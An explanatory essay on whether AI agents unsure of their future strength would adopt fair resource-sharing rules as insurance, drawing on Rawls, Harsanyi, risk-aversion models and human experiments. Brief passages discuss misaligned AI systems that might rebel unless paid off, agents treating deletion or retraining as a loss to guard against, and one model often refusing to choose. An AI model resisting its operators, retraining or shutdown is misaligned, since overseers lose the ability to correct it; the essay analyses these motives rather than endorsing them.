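# Can fair norms emerge among AI agents that insure themselves against becoming weak?

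## What does it mean for a fair norm to come from insurance?

Philosophers and economists have long asked whether self-interest alone could lead people to adopt fair rules. One answer is that it could, because fair rules can serve as insurance. Someone who does not know whether they will be rich or poor has a selfish reason to support rules that protect the poor, just as a homeowner with no wish to help strangers still pays into a fire-insurance pool. The same reasoning may apply to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user or a company. An agent that is strong today may fall behind a newer one and then want the protection it could once have refused to others. The insurance argument is the claim that agents unsure of their future power will, for this reason, support rules that protect the weak.

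Suppose four agents, each working for a different user, share 100 hours of computing time a day. One runs on the newest model and claims free machines so quickly that it gets 70 hours, while the others get 10 each. Everyone expects stronger models soon but doesn't know whose agent will run on the next one. Would the strongest agent accept a rule that guaranteed every agent 20 hours, leaving it with 40?

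Agents already meet in situations like this on a small scale. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) put models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba into four simulated settings where agents serving different users had to share something, such as a compute budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse than a single agent serving everyone. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped the agents that shared a budget, but the researchers supplied those remedies, whereas the insurance argument concerns rules that the agents would want for themselves.

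Insurance differs from the usual proposals for fairness among agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) considers auctions in which agents bid for shared resources with fair starting budgets, and warns that more capable agents may still bid better. In its proposals, fairness comes either from a process outside the agents or from an aversion to inequality built into them. Insurance would be a third source, since it requires neither.

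### The premises

Written out, the argument needs five things to be true:

1. The agents care about their own future.
2. They may become weak.
3. They dislike that risk enough to give something up to reduce it.
4. They can set up a protective rule and keep it.
5. The rule's protection reaches the parties in question.

An agent "cares" in the sense of the first premise if it acts to secure later outcomes for itself, or for the user whose interests it serves, whether or not it feels anything. Even under this definition, present systems fit the premise only loosely. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work well with other agents when they can use them like tools, but have trouble when they must treat them as distinct, long-lived peers with their own goals. An agent that barely recognizes others as lasting peers is unlikely to enter an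 agreement with them.

The second premise is much stronger. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of language models into a single index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has come close to that. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. These figures describe models, not users' agents. An agent can recover by moving to a newer model, but a model that loses the lead has little prospect of regaining it. Because the model's fall is close to certain and only the date is unknown, the protective rule is more like a pension than fire insurance. The model still has a motive to support the rule, but it is harder to find someone to provide the protection, since the newcomer owes the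 old model nothing and must have its own reason to keep the rule.

How much a party would give up depends on how it values gains and losses. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, works through a large case. The United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive lead. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Or they could agree in advance to take 5,000 each. Suppose that each power values every tenfold increase equally. Going from 1 unit to 10,000 takes four tenfold steps, so an even gamble between the two is worth two steps, or 100 units. Each side should therefore prefer any guarantee above 100 units to the gamble, and the deal guarantees 5,000. With these numbers, both sides would still prefer the equal split in a fairly lopsided race, as long as neither puts its rival's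 chances below about 8%.

The result depends heavily on the third premise. A power that valued every unit equally would consider the same gamble worth 5,000.5 units, slightly more than the deal, so it would have no reason to sign.

For agents that may become weak, the argument depends almost entirely on the first four premises. The fifth follows almost automatically, because the agents that want the insurance are the ones the rule protects. The case for protecting parties that were never strong and are not expected to be, such as a small agent that has only ever run one maintenance script, also needs the first four premises, but it needs a separate argument for the fifth. A strong agent does not fear ending up in the small agent's place. Its fear of being overtaken gives it a reason to protect agents that have been overtaken, and the small agent benefits only if something in the rule, or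 in how others apply it, extends that protection to the small agent too.

### Impartial is not the same as egalitarian

An agent has power over others when it can take or withhold what they need, whatever they do in response. This definition is narrower than the one in some work on AI risk. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), for instance, defines power in a way that is "not inherently rivalrous", so two agents can both gain it at once. If the shared pool doubled to 200 hours, all four agents might become more powerful in that sense, but the fastest could still shut the others out, which is what the insurance argument is about.

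A norm is a rule of behaviour that agents follow and expect others to follow, usually with some penalty for breaking it. An impartial norm treats parties alike regardless of which is strong. An egalitarian norm also narrows the gap between strong and weak, or guarantees the weak a minimum.

"Finders keepers," the rule that any agent that claims an idle machine may keep it, is impartial but not egalitarian. It names no agent and would treat a new leader exactly as it treated the old one, but the fastest agent still gets 70 hours. *Fair Resource Allocation for Fleet Intelligence* (2025) uses egalitarian rules as benchmarks for dividing cloud computing among agents. One splits resources evenly and ignores the agents' circumstances. Another, called leximin, gives priority to the worst-off agent, then to the next worst-off, and so on. A rule can also be egalitarian without being impartial. For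 example, "the agent called A must give ten hours a day to the agent called B" narrows a gap today but would widen it if B took the lead.

Uncertainty about its position pushes a selfish agent towards impartial norms, since a rule that favours a named party is a poor bet for anyone who may not be that party. Uncertainty alone does not make the agent favour equality. An agent with an equal chance of landing in each of the four places expects an average of 25 hours both under finders keepers and with the 20-hour guarantee. If it cares only about the average, it has no preference between them. If it instead values each doubling of its hours equally, finders keepers is worth about 16 certain hours to it and the guarantee about 24, a difference due entirely to its dislike of risk. Theorists disagree about which egalitarian rule such an agent would pick, and the most famous dispute is between the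 philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi.

### Imagined and real ignorance

The best-known version of this idea is Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules without knowing what position they will hold under them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes it as a thought experiment, so the ignorance is imagined. The parties agree on principles of justice while knowing nothing of their own talents, wealth or place in society. The thought experiment is meant to help people work out what their moral convictions already commit them to, and it places no new duties on anyone.

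Imagining being the weakest gives an agent a reason to act fairly only if it already wants to be fair. If the strongest of the four agents is selfish, it can work out which rule it would prefer as the weakest and still go on taking 70 hours.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock started from ignorance that people actually have. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), they consider a person choosing the rules for a group's later decisions. The person is "uncertain as to what his own precise role will be" in that long series of decisions, and will win some and lose others. Self-interest then favours rules that do well for someone whose wins and losses fall more or less at random. A 2010 post on the economics site Econlib illustrates the contrast with Rawls using a king, who on Buchanan's approach should back whatever rules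 he expects to serve him best, given everything he knows, including that he is king. The stock example is liability for accidents. People know a great deal about themselves, but not whether they will one day cause an accident or suffer one, so nearly all of them can agree on a rule.

How much real ignorance there is depends partly on the rule. The four agents know exactly who gains from a division of tonight's computing time, but they know much less about who would gain from a rule meant to last five years and cover resources that do not exist yet. Vermeule (2001), a legal scholar, describes an intermediate case, in which a decision will mostly affect the decision-maker's distant descendants. The decision-maker knows their own position but cannot predict their descendants' position well enough to favour them, even by trying. An agent that cared about its successors would be in a similar position.

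Rapid progress in AI adds to this kind of ignorance for people too. Someone who expects AI to upend wages, house prices and share values within a decade can infer little about their future standing from their present salary. The bigger the change they expect, the closer they come to choosing rules without knowing where they will end up. The effect is weaker for anyone who expects early wealth to compound.

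Buchanan and Tullock acknowledged limits to their reasoning. They wrote that, on economic motives alone, members of a dominant group that knows it is dominant would never rationally give the less fortunate an equal part in government. Some movement between groups has to be possible, so that no coalition can count on being permanent. They also assumed that everyone must agree to the basic rules, which stops a strong party from imposing rules to suit itself. The weaker agents in the shared pool have no such veto, so only the strong agent's own uncertainty can lead it to choose fair rules. That might still be enough, since Buchanan and Tullock thought that even a dictator, unable to foresee every issue, may settle on rules that are good for all. But this depends on the dictator's foresight being limited, and a capable AI agent may see further ahead than most.

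In another chapter, *Pareto Optimality, External Costs, and Income Redistribution*, the two economists treat redistribution as "income insurance". An extra unit of income matters less to a person who already has plenty, so a plan that takes from their good years and adds to their bad ones leaves them better off overall. They cannot easily buy such a plan privately, because few people have the money at the outset, sellers could not enforce the contracts, and a policyholder who is sure of a payout may stop trying to earn. A collective scheme that everyone has to join solves some of these problems, though people may still make less effort to earn. But whoever controls the scheme can direct the payments, and simple majority voting does not ensure that the money goes from rich to poor. A careful chooser may therefore want the terms fixed in advance.

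The parties also need to agree before they know how things will turn out. Buchanan and Tullock imagine two hunters who decide how to share the day's catch before they leave. Without that agreement, the hunter who comes home with more would probably credit skill and be very unwilling to give up a fair share. Forethought makes the same point using the example of insuring a house against lightning. The owner and the insurer can both gain from a contract, but only if they make it before lightning strikes.

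### Other reasons for a strong agent to share

A strong agent might leave 20 hours to a weak one for reasons other than insurance. It might be altruistic and value the weak agent's success for its own sake. It might be practising direct reciprocity, giving hours today because the weak agent will return the favour. Or it might fear retaliation, for example if the weak agent could corrupt the shared files.

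These motives can look identical from outside, but they respond to different changes. An agent that shares only for insurance stops when it learns that it will always be strong, while an altruist continues. An agent that shares only in expectation of reciprocity stops when the weak agent has nothing to give back or the two will never meet again. An agent seeking insurance may still share in those cases, because the help it hopes for can come from a stranger who happens to be strong when it becomes weak. Fear of retaliation motivates sharing only while the weak can do real damage, and in that case the strong agent does not fully have power over them.

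The motives get mixed up mainly because an agent's reason for wanting a rule can differ from its reason for keeping it. An agent may want a protective rule purely for insurance, but later follow it because breaking it could mean losing other agents' cooperation.

### What keeps the rule in place

The fourth premise needs some ideas from game theory. A pattern of behaviour is an equilibrium when no party could do better by changing its own behaviour while the others keep theirs the same. An arrangement is self-enforcing when each party keeps to it without an outside enforcer, because any party that broke it would lose more than it gained.

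Whether the loss outweighs the gain depends on how much the agent values the future. The discount factor, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to the next period relative to the present one. With δ = 0.9, ten hours tomorrow are worth nine today, and ten hours the day after are worth 8.1. Suppose the strongest agent could gain 30 hours today by breaking the 20-hour guarantee, but the rule would then collapse and the agent would lose the equivalent of 5 hours on every later day. Those later losses are worth 5 × δ/(1 − δ) today. At δ = 0.9 they are worth 45 hours, so the agent keeps the rule. At δ = 0.8 they are worth 20, so the agent breaks it. The agent keeps the rule when δ is above about 0.86. As *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) recounts, the political scientist Robert Axelrod showed in 1984 that self-interested agents can sustain cooperation in repeated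 dealings if "the shadow of the future" is long enough.

Besides patience, Forethought gives two conditions for a deal between great powers, and both apply to the shared pool. Each side must be able to see what the other is doing, and no single breach can be decisive. If the strongest agent could lock the others out permanently with one night's grab, and be sure of never falling behind again, it would have no later losses to weigh against the gain. Even a δ close to 1 would then not hold it to the rule.

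## Which rule would uncertain agents choose: equality, a floor or the highest average?

Rawls and Harsanyi both start from a self-interested chooser who does not know which position it will hold, yet they recommend different rules. Four imaginary societies from *Fairness Behind the Veil*, a survey of language models by Dong, Ma and colleagues, illustrate the difference. Each society has two incomes, and the chooser has an even chance of getting either. In thousands of dollars, society A pays 100 or 10, B pays 60 or 30, C pays 50 or 35, and D pays everyone 40.

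An agent that wants the highest average income picks A, which averages 55. An agent that insists on equality picks D. A floor is a compromise. The agent sets a minimum, rules out every society that falls below it, and picks the remaining society with the highest average. With a floor of 30 it picks B, and with a floor of 35 it picks C.

Maximin, the rule associated with Rawls, is to choose the arrangement whose worst position is best. The low incomes are 10, 30, 35 and 40, so an agent following maximin would also choose D. But maximin differs from a preference for equality. If a fifth society paid 90 or 41, the agent would choose it over D, accepting a gap of 49 between the two incomes to raise the lower one by 1.

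### Harsanyi's case for the highest average utility

*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) argues that a rational chooser with an equal chance of landing in any position would pick the society with the highest average utility. Utility is a number for how much an outcome matters to the chooser. Under uncertainty, a rational chooser maximises expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. If a society has n positions, each with probability 1/n, the chooser's expected utility is (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n, which is the society's average utility.

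Harsanyi gives two defences of assuming an equal chance of being in each position. First, someone with no reason to think one position more likely than another should treat them as equally likely. Second, the assumption expresses the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight. Only the first defence matters to a selfish agent.

Such an agent also has an easier task than Harsanyi's chooser, who must imagine having each person's tastes as well as their income. Harsanyi thinks people can do this because the same basic psychological laws govern them all, but that assumption might fail for AI agents of very different designs. An agent buying insurance doesn't need the assumption, because it keeps its own goals and is unsure only of its future position.

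Harsanyi's rule maximizes average utility, not average income. Correcting Rawls, Arrow (1973) points out in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* that the rule does not assume a chooser who is indifferent to risk, because the utility numbers already reflect how much the chooser dislikes it. Arrow adds that a chooser who dislikes risk at all will want an "insurance agreement" under which the more successful share with the less successful.

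For a selfish agent, then, choosing a society from behind the veil is the same problem as choosing a gamble. Kariv and Zame (2009), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, prove this under standard assumptions about consistent choice. If an agent gives no weight to what others receive, an even chance of being the person with 100 or the person with 10 is simply an even chance of 100 or 10. (Many of the selfish people in their experiment chose this way, though a substantial number did not.)

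### How much risk aversion does equality take?

Economists often describe an agent's dislike of risk with one number, γ (gamma), the coefficient of relative risk aversion. The utility of an income x is x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or the logarithm of x when γ = 1. An agent with γ = 0 is risk-neutral and values every dollar equally. An agent with γ = 1 values every doubling of income equally, and agents with a higher γ give more weight to bad outcomes. "Constant relative" risk aversion means γ is the same at every income, so multiplying all the incomes by ten would not change the agent's choice.

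To compare the societies, we can ask what sure income the agent would find exactly as good as each gamble. For a high income h and a low income l, the answer is

[½h^(1−γ) + ½l^(1−γ)]^(1/(1−γ)).

With γ = 1 this becomes the square root of h × l. For society A, that is the square root of 1,000, or 31.6. The table gives the sure income for each society, in thousands of dollars, with the agent's choice in bold.

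| Society | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (100 or 10) | **55** | 31.6 | 18.2 | 12.6 |
| B (60 or 30) | 45 | **42.4** | 40 | 36.3 |
| C (50 or 35) | 42.5 | 41.8 | **41.2** | 39.97 |
| D (40 for all) | 40 | 40 | 40 | **40** |

The choice moves from A to B at a γ of about 0.5, from B to C at about 1.3, and from C to D at just under 4. These agents are all equally uncertain about their position and all maximise expected utility, but only those that dislike risk strongly choose D.

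Maximin is at the far end of the same scale. As γ grows without limit, the value of each society falls towards its low income, so the agent ranks the societies by their worst position. Arrow proves the general result that maximin is a limiting case of average utility.

How much risk aversion an agent needs to choose equality also depends on how much equality lowers the average. Moving from A to D lowers the average income from 55 to 40. But the shared pool is fixed at 100 hours, so equality removes the risk without lowering the average. An agent with an equal chance of each of the four places would therefore prefer 25 hours for everyone to any unequal division, however slight its aversion to risk. Arrow gives the standard economic reason why sharing might shrink the total: if taxes on productive people are high enough, they work less, and eventually less is left to hand out. Agents could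 face a similar loss if the slower ones wasted the hours they received.

### Rawls's case for maximin

Rawls did not think that maximin was a good rule for everyday decisions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his view, it is rational under three conditions:

1. The chooser has little or no basis for estimating probabilities.
2. The minimum that maximin secures is acceptable, and the chooser cares relatively little about gaining more.
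3. The alternatives have worst outcomes that the chooser could not accept.

Rawls believed that the original position meets all three conditions. The parties are choosing the basic structure of their society, they can never renegotiate, and they might lose their basic liberties under a rule that maximises utility. A person need not be timid to refuse that gamble. People who enjoy risk still insure their homes, and a keen gambler might be born into a society that forbids gambling. Rawls later said that the second and third conditions matter most.

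Harsanyi replies with the example of a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Maximin ranks options only by their worst outcomes, so it favours the dull job however safe the flight and however good the other job, and it would also rule out ever crossing a street.

The objection applies even if the chooser refuses to think about probabilities. Harsanyi argues that following maximin amounts to acting as if the worst outcome were certain, or nearly so, and that ignorance gives no reason to believe this. He accepts that maximin sometimes leads to sensible decisions, but says this happens only where maximising expected utility would do about as well.

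Rawls's defenders answer that maximin can be a bad rule in general and still be right in special cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Rawls's own example of a choice between a gamble that pays 0 or n and one that pays 1/n or 1. When n is 1,000, maximin favours the second gamble because its worst outcome is better, even though it pays at most 1 and the first could pay 1,000. That choice would normally look absurd, but it makes sense if the chooser will die without at least 1/1,000, because only the second gamble guarantees survival.

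This reply works, but expected utility theory can accommodate it. A chooser who puts death far enough below every other outcome will also take the second gamble. Harsanyi and Rawls still disagree about cases where nobody can estimate the odds. Harsanyi would treat the positions as equally likely, while Rawls would refuse to stake so much on a guess. An agent looking ahead to several generations of new AI systems could face such a case, because it may have no good estimate of where it will rank.

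Rawls may be right about such cases, but his argument for maximin is strongest against rules that guarantee no minimum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that maximin is not a rational strategy, even in the original position, when the alternative is to maximise average utility while guaranteeing basic liberties, equal opportunities and a social minimum. If the floor is high enough, the worst outcome is no longer intolerable, so the third condition fails. In the four societies, a chooser who could live acceptably on 30 would not have this reason to prefer D to B.

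Rawls had other grounds for favouring the worst-off. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), he distinguished maximin as a standard of fair distribution from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and defended the first without relying on the second. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, traces the disagreement to different moral ideals. Rawls's model expresses autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's expresses impersonality. Rawls's ideals may give a person good reason to favour the worst-off, but they give a purely selfish agent none, so the insurance argument can use only the part of his case that concerns risk.

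### What happens when the agents know the odds

Agents often have some idea of who is likely to win, and this affects their common interest. In Forethought's example of a race between the United States and China, the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1. Both powers have γ = 1, so they value each tenfold increase equally. Winning brings four tenfold increases over losing, so a power that wins with probability p expects 4p of them on average and values the race as much as 10^(4p) units for certain.

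At even odds the formula gives 100 units, as before. At p = 0.9 the race is worth 3,981 units to the stronger power, which still prefers an even split of 5,000 each. At p = 0.95 the race is worth 6,310, and the stronger power refuses the split. Its preference changes where 10^(4p) equals 5,000, at p of about 0.92, when the weaker power has about a 0.08 chance of winning.

Beyond those odds a deal is still possible, but it favours the likely winner. A power with a 99% chance of winning would demand at least 91% of the resources. The joint gain from a deal, which is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side has received what the race is worth to it, also shrinks as the odds become more uneven. Forethought puts it at 9,800 units when the odds are even and 879 when they are 99 to 1.

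The range of odds depends heavily on γ. With γ = 2, a power would accept the even split until its chance of winning passed 99.99%. With γ = 0, the two powers would never both accept it, whatever the odds, because at least one of them always expects more from the race. A power following maximin would accept at any odds short of certain victory, because its worst outcome without a deal is always 1 unit.

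Even at 50–50 odds, an equal split is only one of the deals both powers would accept. Each prefers any share above 100 units to the race, so both would also accept 9,800 for one and 200 for the other. Risk aversion explains why each side wants a guaranteed minimum, but how they divide the rest depends on bargaining.

The powers might instead agree on an impartial rule, under which whoever wins keeps a fixed share. With γ = 1, each power wants the winner's share to equal that power's own chance of winning. A power with an 80% chance wants the winner to keep 80%, while its rival wants the winner to keep 20%. They both want half only at even odds. Forethought similarly concludes from Harsanyi's argument that the more evenly the parties share their ignorance, the more their agreement should resemble the arrangement that maximises welfare.

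### What this means for the goals of AI agents

Suppose an AI agent's goal is to produce as much of something as possible, and every extra unit of resources produces the same amount. Its utility is then linear in resources, so γ = 0, and it picks society A and buys no insurance, however uncertain its future. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) discusses what this implies for misaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with those of the people who run them. Paying a risk-neutral system enough to outbid rebellion would be unaffordable, but a sufficiently risk-averse one might cooperate for a modest payment. With Forethought's numbers and even odds, a risk-neutral system would require more than 5,000 units, and a risk-averse one with γ = 1 just over 100.

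An agent with a linear goal can still get diminishing returns from resources. An agent that values every task equally will want to insure its computing time if the first ten hours complete most of its tasks and later hours add little. Other goals have a limit. An agent that only has to keep one service running gains almost nothing from hours beyond those it needs, which comes close to Rawls's second condition.

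An agent with linear utility may also sell insurance to more risk-averse agents, which can increase inequality. In an example from Forethought, Annie is risk-neutral and Bob has γ = 1. Each will have 100 units if total resources are large and 10 if they are small, with even odds. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 in the good case, and Annie agrees to pay Bob 8 in the bad one. Both prefer this deal, because Annie's average rises from 55 to 66 and the guaranteed amount Bob would accept in place of his prospects rises from 31.6 to 35.5. But without the deal they would have been equal in either case, whereas now Annie has 130 and Bob 70 in the good case, and Annie has 2 and Bob 18 in the bad one.

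Existing models range from nearly risk-neutral to considerably risk-averse. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues asked models to choose between sure sums and coin flips that paid either half or one and a half times a given average (*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, 2026). When the average was $10, GPT-5.6 Sol valued the flip at its average, while Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash valued it about 5% lower. At $10 million, the discount grew to about 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 15% for the other two. Claude Sonnet 5's discount grew from 10% to 24%.

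At $10 million, these discounts correspond to a γ of about 0.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.1 for Opus 5 and Gemini, and 1.9 for Sonnet 5. An agent with a γ of 0.6 or 1.1 would choose society B, and one with a γ of 1.9 would choose C. At $10, every model except Sonnet 5 has a γ low enough to choose A. No model comes near the γ of 4 that leads to D. This conversion is rough because a model whose caution grows with the stakes does not have a constant γ. Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what models do as agents.

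The same researchers found that newer models tend to be more risk-neutral, apparently because they more often calculate the expected value and follow it. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 are exceptions, and Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose. When the researchers told models that their winnings would determine something else, such as how many extra processors they would receive, all but one of the nine models changed their choices, nearly always towards caution. The exception was GPT-5.6 Sol. If agents like it became the norm, few of them would want insurance.

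The prospect of total loss could reverse this. An agent may face deletion, or retraining that replaces its goals. If the loser in Forethought's race keeps 0.01 units instead of 1, then with γ = 1 and even odds, the race is worth 10 sure units instead of 100. If the loser keeps 0.0001, it is worth 1. As the loser's share approaches zero, so does the value of the race, even for a strong favourite. An agent with these preferences would accept almost any guarantee, much as if it followed maximin.

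Deletion does not have this effect on every agent. An agent with linear utility treats deletion as ending up with zero units, and would still take a 51% chance of everything over a guaranteed half. An agent that expects a successor to pursue the same goals may lose little by being deleted. Harsanyi's objection about the flight to Chicago also applies here, since almost anything an agent does could destroy it. An agent that refused every such risk could hardly act, so it has to weigh how likely each one is.

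An agent that fears ruin above all else therefore has more reason to want a floor than equality. If it needs 30 to survive, society B protects it as well as D does and has a higher average. Some models already treat certain losses this way. Mikaelson and colleagues describe scenarios in which an outcome below a threshold had a stated drastic consequence, such as a bridge closing or a bank being seized. Some models appeared to treat the threshold as a limit they must not cross, and rewording the question barely changed their answers.

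Developers can also train an agent to dislike risk. Dhoot and colleagues trained four open models on a written description of a risk-averse character, whose utility from x dollars is −e^(−0.01x). This character values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38. It becomes far more cautious with larger sums, because a dollar beyond the first several hundred is worth almost nothing to it. Under this formula, society A is worth $10,069, B $30,069, C $35,069 and D $40,000, which is almost exactly the maximin ranking.

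The training made the models substantially more risk-averse, though the two Gemma models took on the character much more readily than the two Qwen models. As a side effect, all four also became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. An agent with both tendencies may favor a rule that protects it against becoming weak but be too impatient to keep it.

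## What do people choose when they do not know their position?

Rawls predicted that people who did not know their position would put the worst-off first, and Harsanyi predicted that they would maximise average utility. Researchers have tested these predictions by paying people to choose a rule before they learn how much they will receive under it. Unlike the parties in Rawls's original position, participants know their own talents and tastes. But they really do not know what they will receive, because a random draw or an unfamiliar task decides who gets what.

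### A floor is more popular than maximin

In the best-known experiments, students in groups of five chose a rule for dividing income. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, report on 98 sessions at universities in the United States, Canada and Poland. They had published their first results with Cheryl Eavey in 1987, and other researchers have since repeated the design with AI agents. Each student first read about four principles:

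1. Make the lowest income as high as possible (maximin).
2. Make the average income as high as possible.
3. Make the average as high as possible after guaranteeing a floor.
4. Make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

In most sessions the students then practised alone. They chose a principle, drew a slip that assigned them to one of five income classes, and received $1 for every $10,000 of income on the slip. In one practice table, incomes ranged from $15,000 to $21,000 in the most equal society and from $12,000 to $32,000 in the least equal, so a higher minimum came with a lower maximum.

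Next the group discussed the principles, typically for about 25 minutes. In nearly all sessions, it had to agree on one unanimously by secret ballot. The students did not know which sets of incomes the researchers had prepared. A draw would give each student a place in one of the sets that fitted the group's principle. If the group could not agree, the researchers would pick a set at random.

Of the 81 groups that reached a decision, 78% chose the highest average with a floor. Ten chose the highest average without a floor, and only one chose maximin. The pattern was similar in all three countries, although Polish groups set much higher floors, averaging nearly $20,000 compared with about $11,000 in North America.

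The recorded discussions suggest why the floor was so popular. Students wanted nobody to starve but worried that a high minimum would discourage work. Some were thinking of themselves. One argued for a guarantee because nobody knew which skills the coming task would reward. Another, in a group that chose the highest average, said, "I just hope to hell I don't find myself on the bottom." Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher Richard Hare, who compared a floor to fire insurance, which rules out a calamity without making the worst outcome as good as possible.

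Group discussion tends to produce compromises, and every member personally preferred the winning principle in only 20 of the 76 groups that agreed unanimously. But the students leaned towards a floor from the start. When they first ranked the principles, 57% put the floor first and 10% put maximin first. After the group decision, the figures were 70% and 4%.

People who choose alone also tend to reject maximin. Hörisch (2008), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, asked German students to divide 12 units of money between two roles before learning which role they would have. The first role began with all 12, and every unit moved to the second lost half its value. Maximin requires moving eight units, which leaves both roles with 4. The 131 students moved 3.48 units on average; 27.5% moved nothing, and 13.7% chose the equal split. The published version, Schildberg-Hörisch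 (2010), also concludes that only a minority follows maximin.

The theory of risk aversion predicts roughly this. To choose the equal split, a selfish student who considered only these 12 units would need a risk aversion (γ) of about 4, which is higher than most people's.

Other experiments have found similar shares. *Friedman, Harsanyi, Rawls, Boulding* (Traub, Seidl and colleagues, 2003) compared ten standards for judging income distributions and found little support for leximin, the stricter relative of maximin, but a good deal for expected utility. *Justice, What Money Can Buy* (Teng, Wang and Yang) reports that 9% of Traub's subjects followed Rawls's principle. Hörisch cites two further experiments in which about a fifth of participants did so.

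People choose equality much more often when it does not reduce the total. In a 1979 experiment by Curtis, which Hörisch describes, people divided three dollars between the higher and the lower scorer on a test of motor skill. As in the agents' shared pool, splitting the money equally left the total unchanged. Of the people who did not know whether they had scored high or low, 52% chose in line with maximin, compared with 13% of those who knew.

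Not knowing their position can also lead people away from protecting the worst-off. In *Decisions behind the veil*, Bruner (2018) found wide support for utilitarianism, the view that the best arrangement has the highest total welfare. Participants also supported fair equality of opportunity, but gave it lower priority. Huang, Greene and Bazerman stated a similar result in the title of their 2019 paper, *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*. Even a purely selfish chooser might favour the greater good. Suppose a rule decides whether one person dies or nine do, and the chooser is equally likely to be any of the ten. Saving the nine gives the chooser a 90% chance of survival instead of 10%.

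### When falling behind makes the next task harder

Rawls's argument was about losing things that people need for almost any plan of life, such as rights, opportunities and a basic income. People do not need a few dollars from a laboratory experiment in the same way. Teng and colleagues therefore designed an experiment in which people who received a low payoff also lost a tool they needed later.

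Pairs of students at National Taiwan University faced the same kind of division as Hörisch's students, but with larger amounts. The most unequal option gave one student 240 units and the other nothing, and the equal split gave each 80. Both students chose before they knew their roles, and the computer then randomly picked one of their two choices to carry out.

Afterwards everyone had two minutes to drag as many on-screen sliders as possible to exactly the halfway point, earning 30 units for each. The tool displayed the slider's current position. In practice rounds the students had completed about 13 sliders with the tool and fewer than six without it, so they knew how much it helped.

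The researchers varied the minimum a student had to receive in the division to keep the display. When the minimum was 0, everyone kept the display, and 14.3% of students (10 of 70) chose the equal split. When the minimum was 75, only the equal split let both students keep the display, and 54.1% (33 of 61) chose that split.

Students could prefer the equal split without disliking risk. The most unequal option paid 120 units on average, 40 more than the equal split, but carried a 50% chance of losing the display. If the display helped a student complete just three more sliders, worth 90 units, this risk reduced the option's average value by 45 units, making the equal split the better bet. The display typically helped with about seven. The researchers estimated that 22 of the 33 students who chose the equal split were maximising their own expected utility, including some who liked risk and some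 who avoided it.

A threshold of 35 helps distinguish people who chose the equal split as insurance from those who valued equality for its own sake. At this threshold, both students could keep the display under an option that paid 160 and 40, which averaged 20 units more than the equal split of 80 each. People who wanted only to protect the display should have switched to this option, while those who valued equality for its own sake should have stayed with the equal split. The share choosing 160 and 40 rose from 11.4% at a threshold of 0 to 21.4% at 35, although a difference of that size could be due to chance. In the statistical analysis, expected utility helped to predict the choices at a threshold of 35, but a separate preference for the equal split did not.

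The students at the 75 threshold chose equality mainly because nothing less would protect them both. If a smaller transfer had been enough, they would have had the same reason to choose a floor. Thresholds also widen the range of agents that might want insurance. An agent with linear utility has no use for insurance if a bad outcome only leaves it with fewer resources now, but it does have a use for it if the shortage also damages its ability to earn more later. In the shared pool, for example, an agent with too few hours to keep its software working might fail at all its later tasks.

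The stakes were still small. The average student received about US$16, and losing the display meant a poor score on one two-minute task. The results were also less clear in later experiments, when Teng and colleagues removed the threshold. Students instead divided a margin of error, which determined how close to the middle a slider had to be. Equal margins gave them no advantage on average. When students divided only the margins, 35% chose the equal option, compared with 21% when they divided only money. The share was 14% when one choice affected both money and margins, and 66% among students who had just made the money decision. With so little at stake, the order and combination of the tasks seem to have mattered a great deal.

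### Insurance or fairness?

People might choose a protective rule behind the veil to insure themselves or to be fair to others. Hörisch separated the two motives by having students make the same decision with nobody in the second role. The computer still assigned each student a role at random, but the other role's money went to no one, so only their attitude to risk could matter. They moved 3.07 units on average, 88% as far as when another person would receive the other share.

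Men moved almost the same amount in the lottery (2.72 units) as with a partner (2.81). Women moved 3.69 units in the lottery and 5.00 with a partner, a statistically significant increase. Equal splits were also rarer in the lottery (4.2%) than with a partner (13.7%). Insurance can therefore account for most of the sharing in this experiment, but not for all of the support for full equality.

Frignani and Ponti (2012), in *Risk versus Social Preferences under the Veil of Ignorance*, estimate that risk aversion alone is enough to explain what people choose. Teng and colleagues ran a version of Hörisch's comparison and found no significant difference between 38 students playing alone and students with a partner. A sample that small could easily miss a modest concern for others.

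Traub and colleagues asked people to choose both for themselves and as neutral umpires. When participants did not know the odds of each income, they favoured equality more for themselves than they did as umpires, which is what an insurance motive predicts. When they knew the odds, they favoured equality more as umpires. Unknown odds are also the first of Rawls's three conditions for maximin.

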